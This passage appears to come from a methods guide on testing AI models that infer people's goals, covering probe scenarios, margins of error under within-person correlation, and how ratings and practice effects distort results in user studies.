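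An assistant that must infer a goal needs at least three probes of this kind. A script can run them cheaply at first, and live participants can then act them out from private instructions.

- **A mistaken demonstrator.** The person collects a plum, then turns back and collects only lemons. The assistant should become less sure of plums and end up collecting lemons. A mistake that the person never corrects makes a poor test, because no observer could tell it from a preference.
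- **A change of goal.** Halfway through, a message on the person's screen changes the goal from lemons to plums. The researchers count how many of the person's moves it takes before the assistant considers plums more likely, and how many lemons it collects in the meantime.
- **An unusual style.** The person walks up to a lemon and stops beside it, takes a long route, or stands still for several steps to read the instructions. A pause that carries no information should leave the assistant's estimate alone, which the assistant in the corridor game would fail to do.

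Passing every trial in a short test is weak evidence that an assistant is safe. If it passes 20 independent trials out of 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

### How many people to test

Suppose that an assistant misreads the goal in 12 per cent of 200 games, as in the fruit-collecting study. If the games are independent, the 95 per cent margin of error is

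$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{200}} \approx 0.045,$$

or 4.5 percentage points either way. But games played by the same person are not independent. Someone who dithers in one game will probably dither in the next.

The *within-person correlation* $\rho$ measures how alike one person's games are. If each person plays $m$ games, the margin grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$. With ten people, 20 games each and $\rho = 0.1$, the factor is $\sqrt{2.9} \approx 1.7$ and the margin is about 7.7 points. The 200 games give only about as much information as 69 independent games, and the true rate of misreading could plausibly be from 4 to 20 per cent.

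Even a correlation of 0.1 means that the rate at which the assistant misreads each person has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. It might misread one person a quarter of the time and another almost never.

Recruiting more people helps much more than asking the same people to play longer:

| People | Games each | Total games | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 7.7 points |
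| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 6.6 points |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 6.2 points |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 5.1 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 4.5 points |

Twenty people who play 200 games between them give a more precise estimate than ten who play 1,000. With ten people and $\rho = 0.1$, the margin can never fall below 6.4 points, however many games they play. The margins given here for small groups are also slightly too small. For ten people, a multiplier of about 2.26 is more appropriate than 1.96, which raises the 7.7-point margin to 8.9.

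DeepMind's sphere game had a single demonstrator, so it provides no estimate of how much people vary. If $\rho$ were 0.1 and the average rate 12 per cent, one person's rate could easily be 10 points away from the average, and it would be impossible to tell from the data.

### Ratings and practice

People's ratings measure something that scores leave out, such as whether the assistant was tiring to work with. Wang and colleagues asked participants to rank the agents by how well they cooperated, and the rankings were generally consistent with the scores. However, the game displayed the score, and at least one screen offered five yuan extra for reaching 160 points with any agent, so participants had good reason to judge their partners by points. In Siu and colleagues' Hanabi study, by contrast, scores predicted people's ratings only weakly.

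Neither measure can replace a record of the goal the assistant inferred. A polite, cautious assistant may get good ratings while inferring very little. A more specific question can help. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, asked participants whether the assistant had understood their intentions. But participants can judge only what they see, and an assistant that does nothing because it is unsure of the goal looks the same as one that has misread the goal and can't reach the object it is trying to fetch.

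Practice can distort both scores and ratings. In the Minecraft study, people were probably faster the fifth time they built their house. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore arranged the four conditions in a *Latin square*, a design in which each condition appears equally often in each position. This spreads the benefit of practice evenly over the conditions. But a habit learned with one assistant can still carry over to the next, for example if someone learns to exaggerate every movement for a slow assistant. Comparing only the first assistant each person met would avoid this problem, but with 16 people and four conditions, it would leave only four people per condition.

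People also learn how to make themselves understood. If the program wipes the assistant's memory between games and its weights are fixed, any steady improvement over repeated games must come from the person. That may be fine in a product that someone will use for years. But a person's first few games are the best evidence of whether the assistant can read someone who has not yet adapted to it, so researchers should report those games separately.
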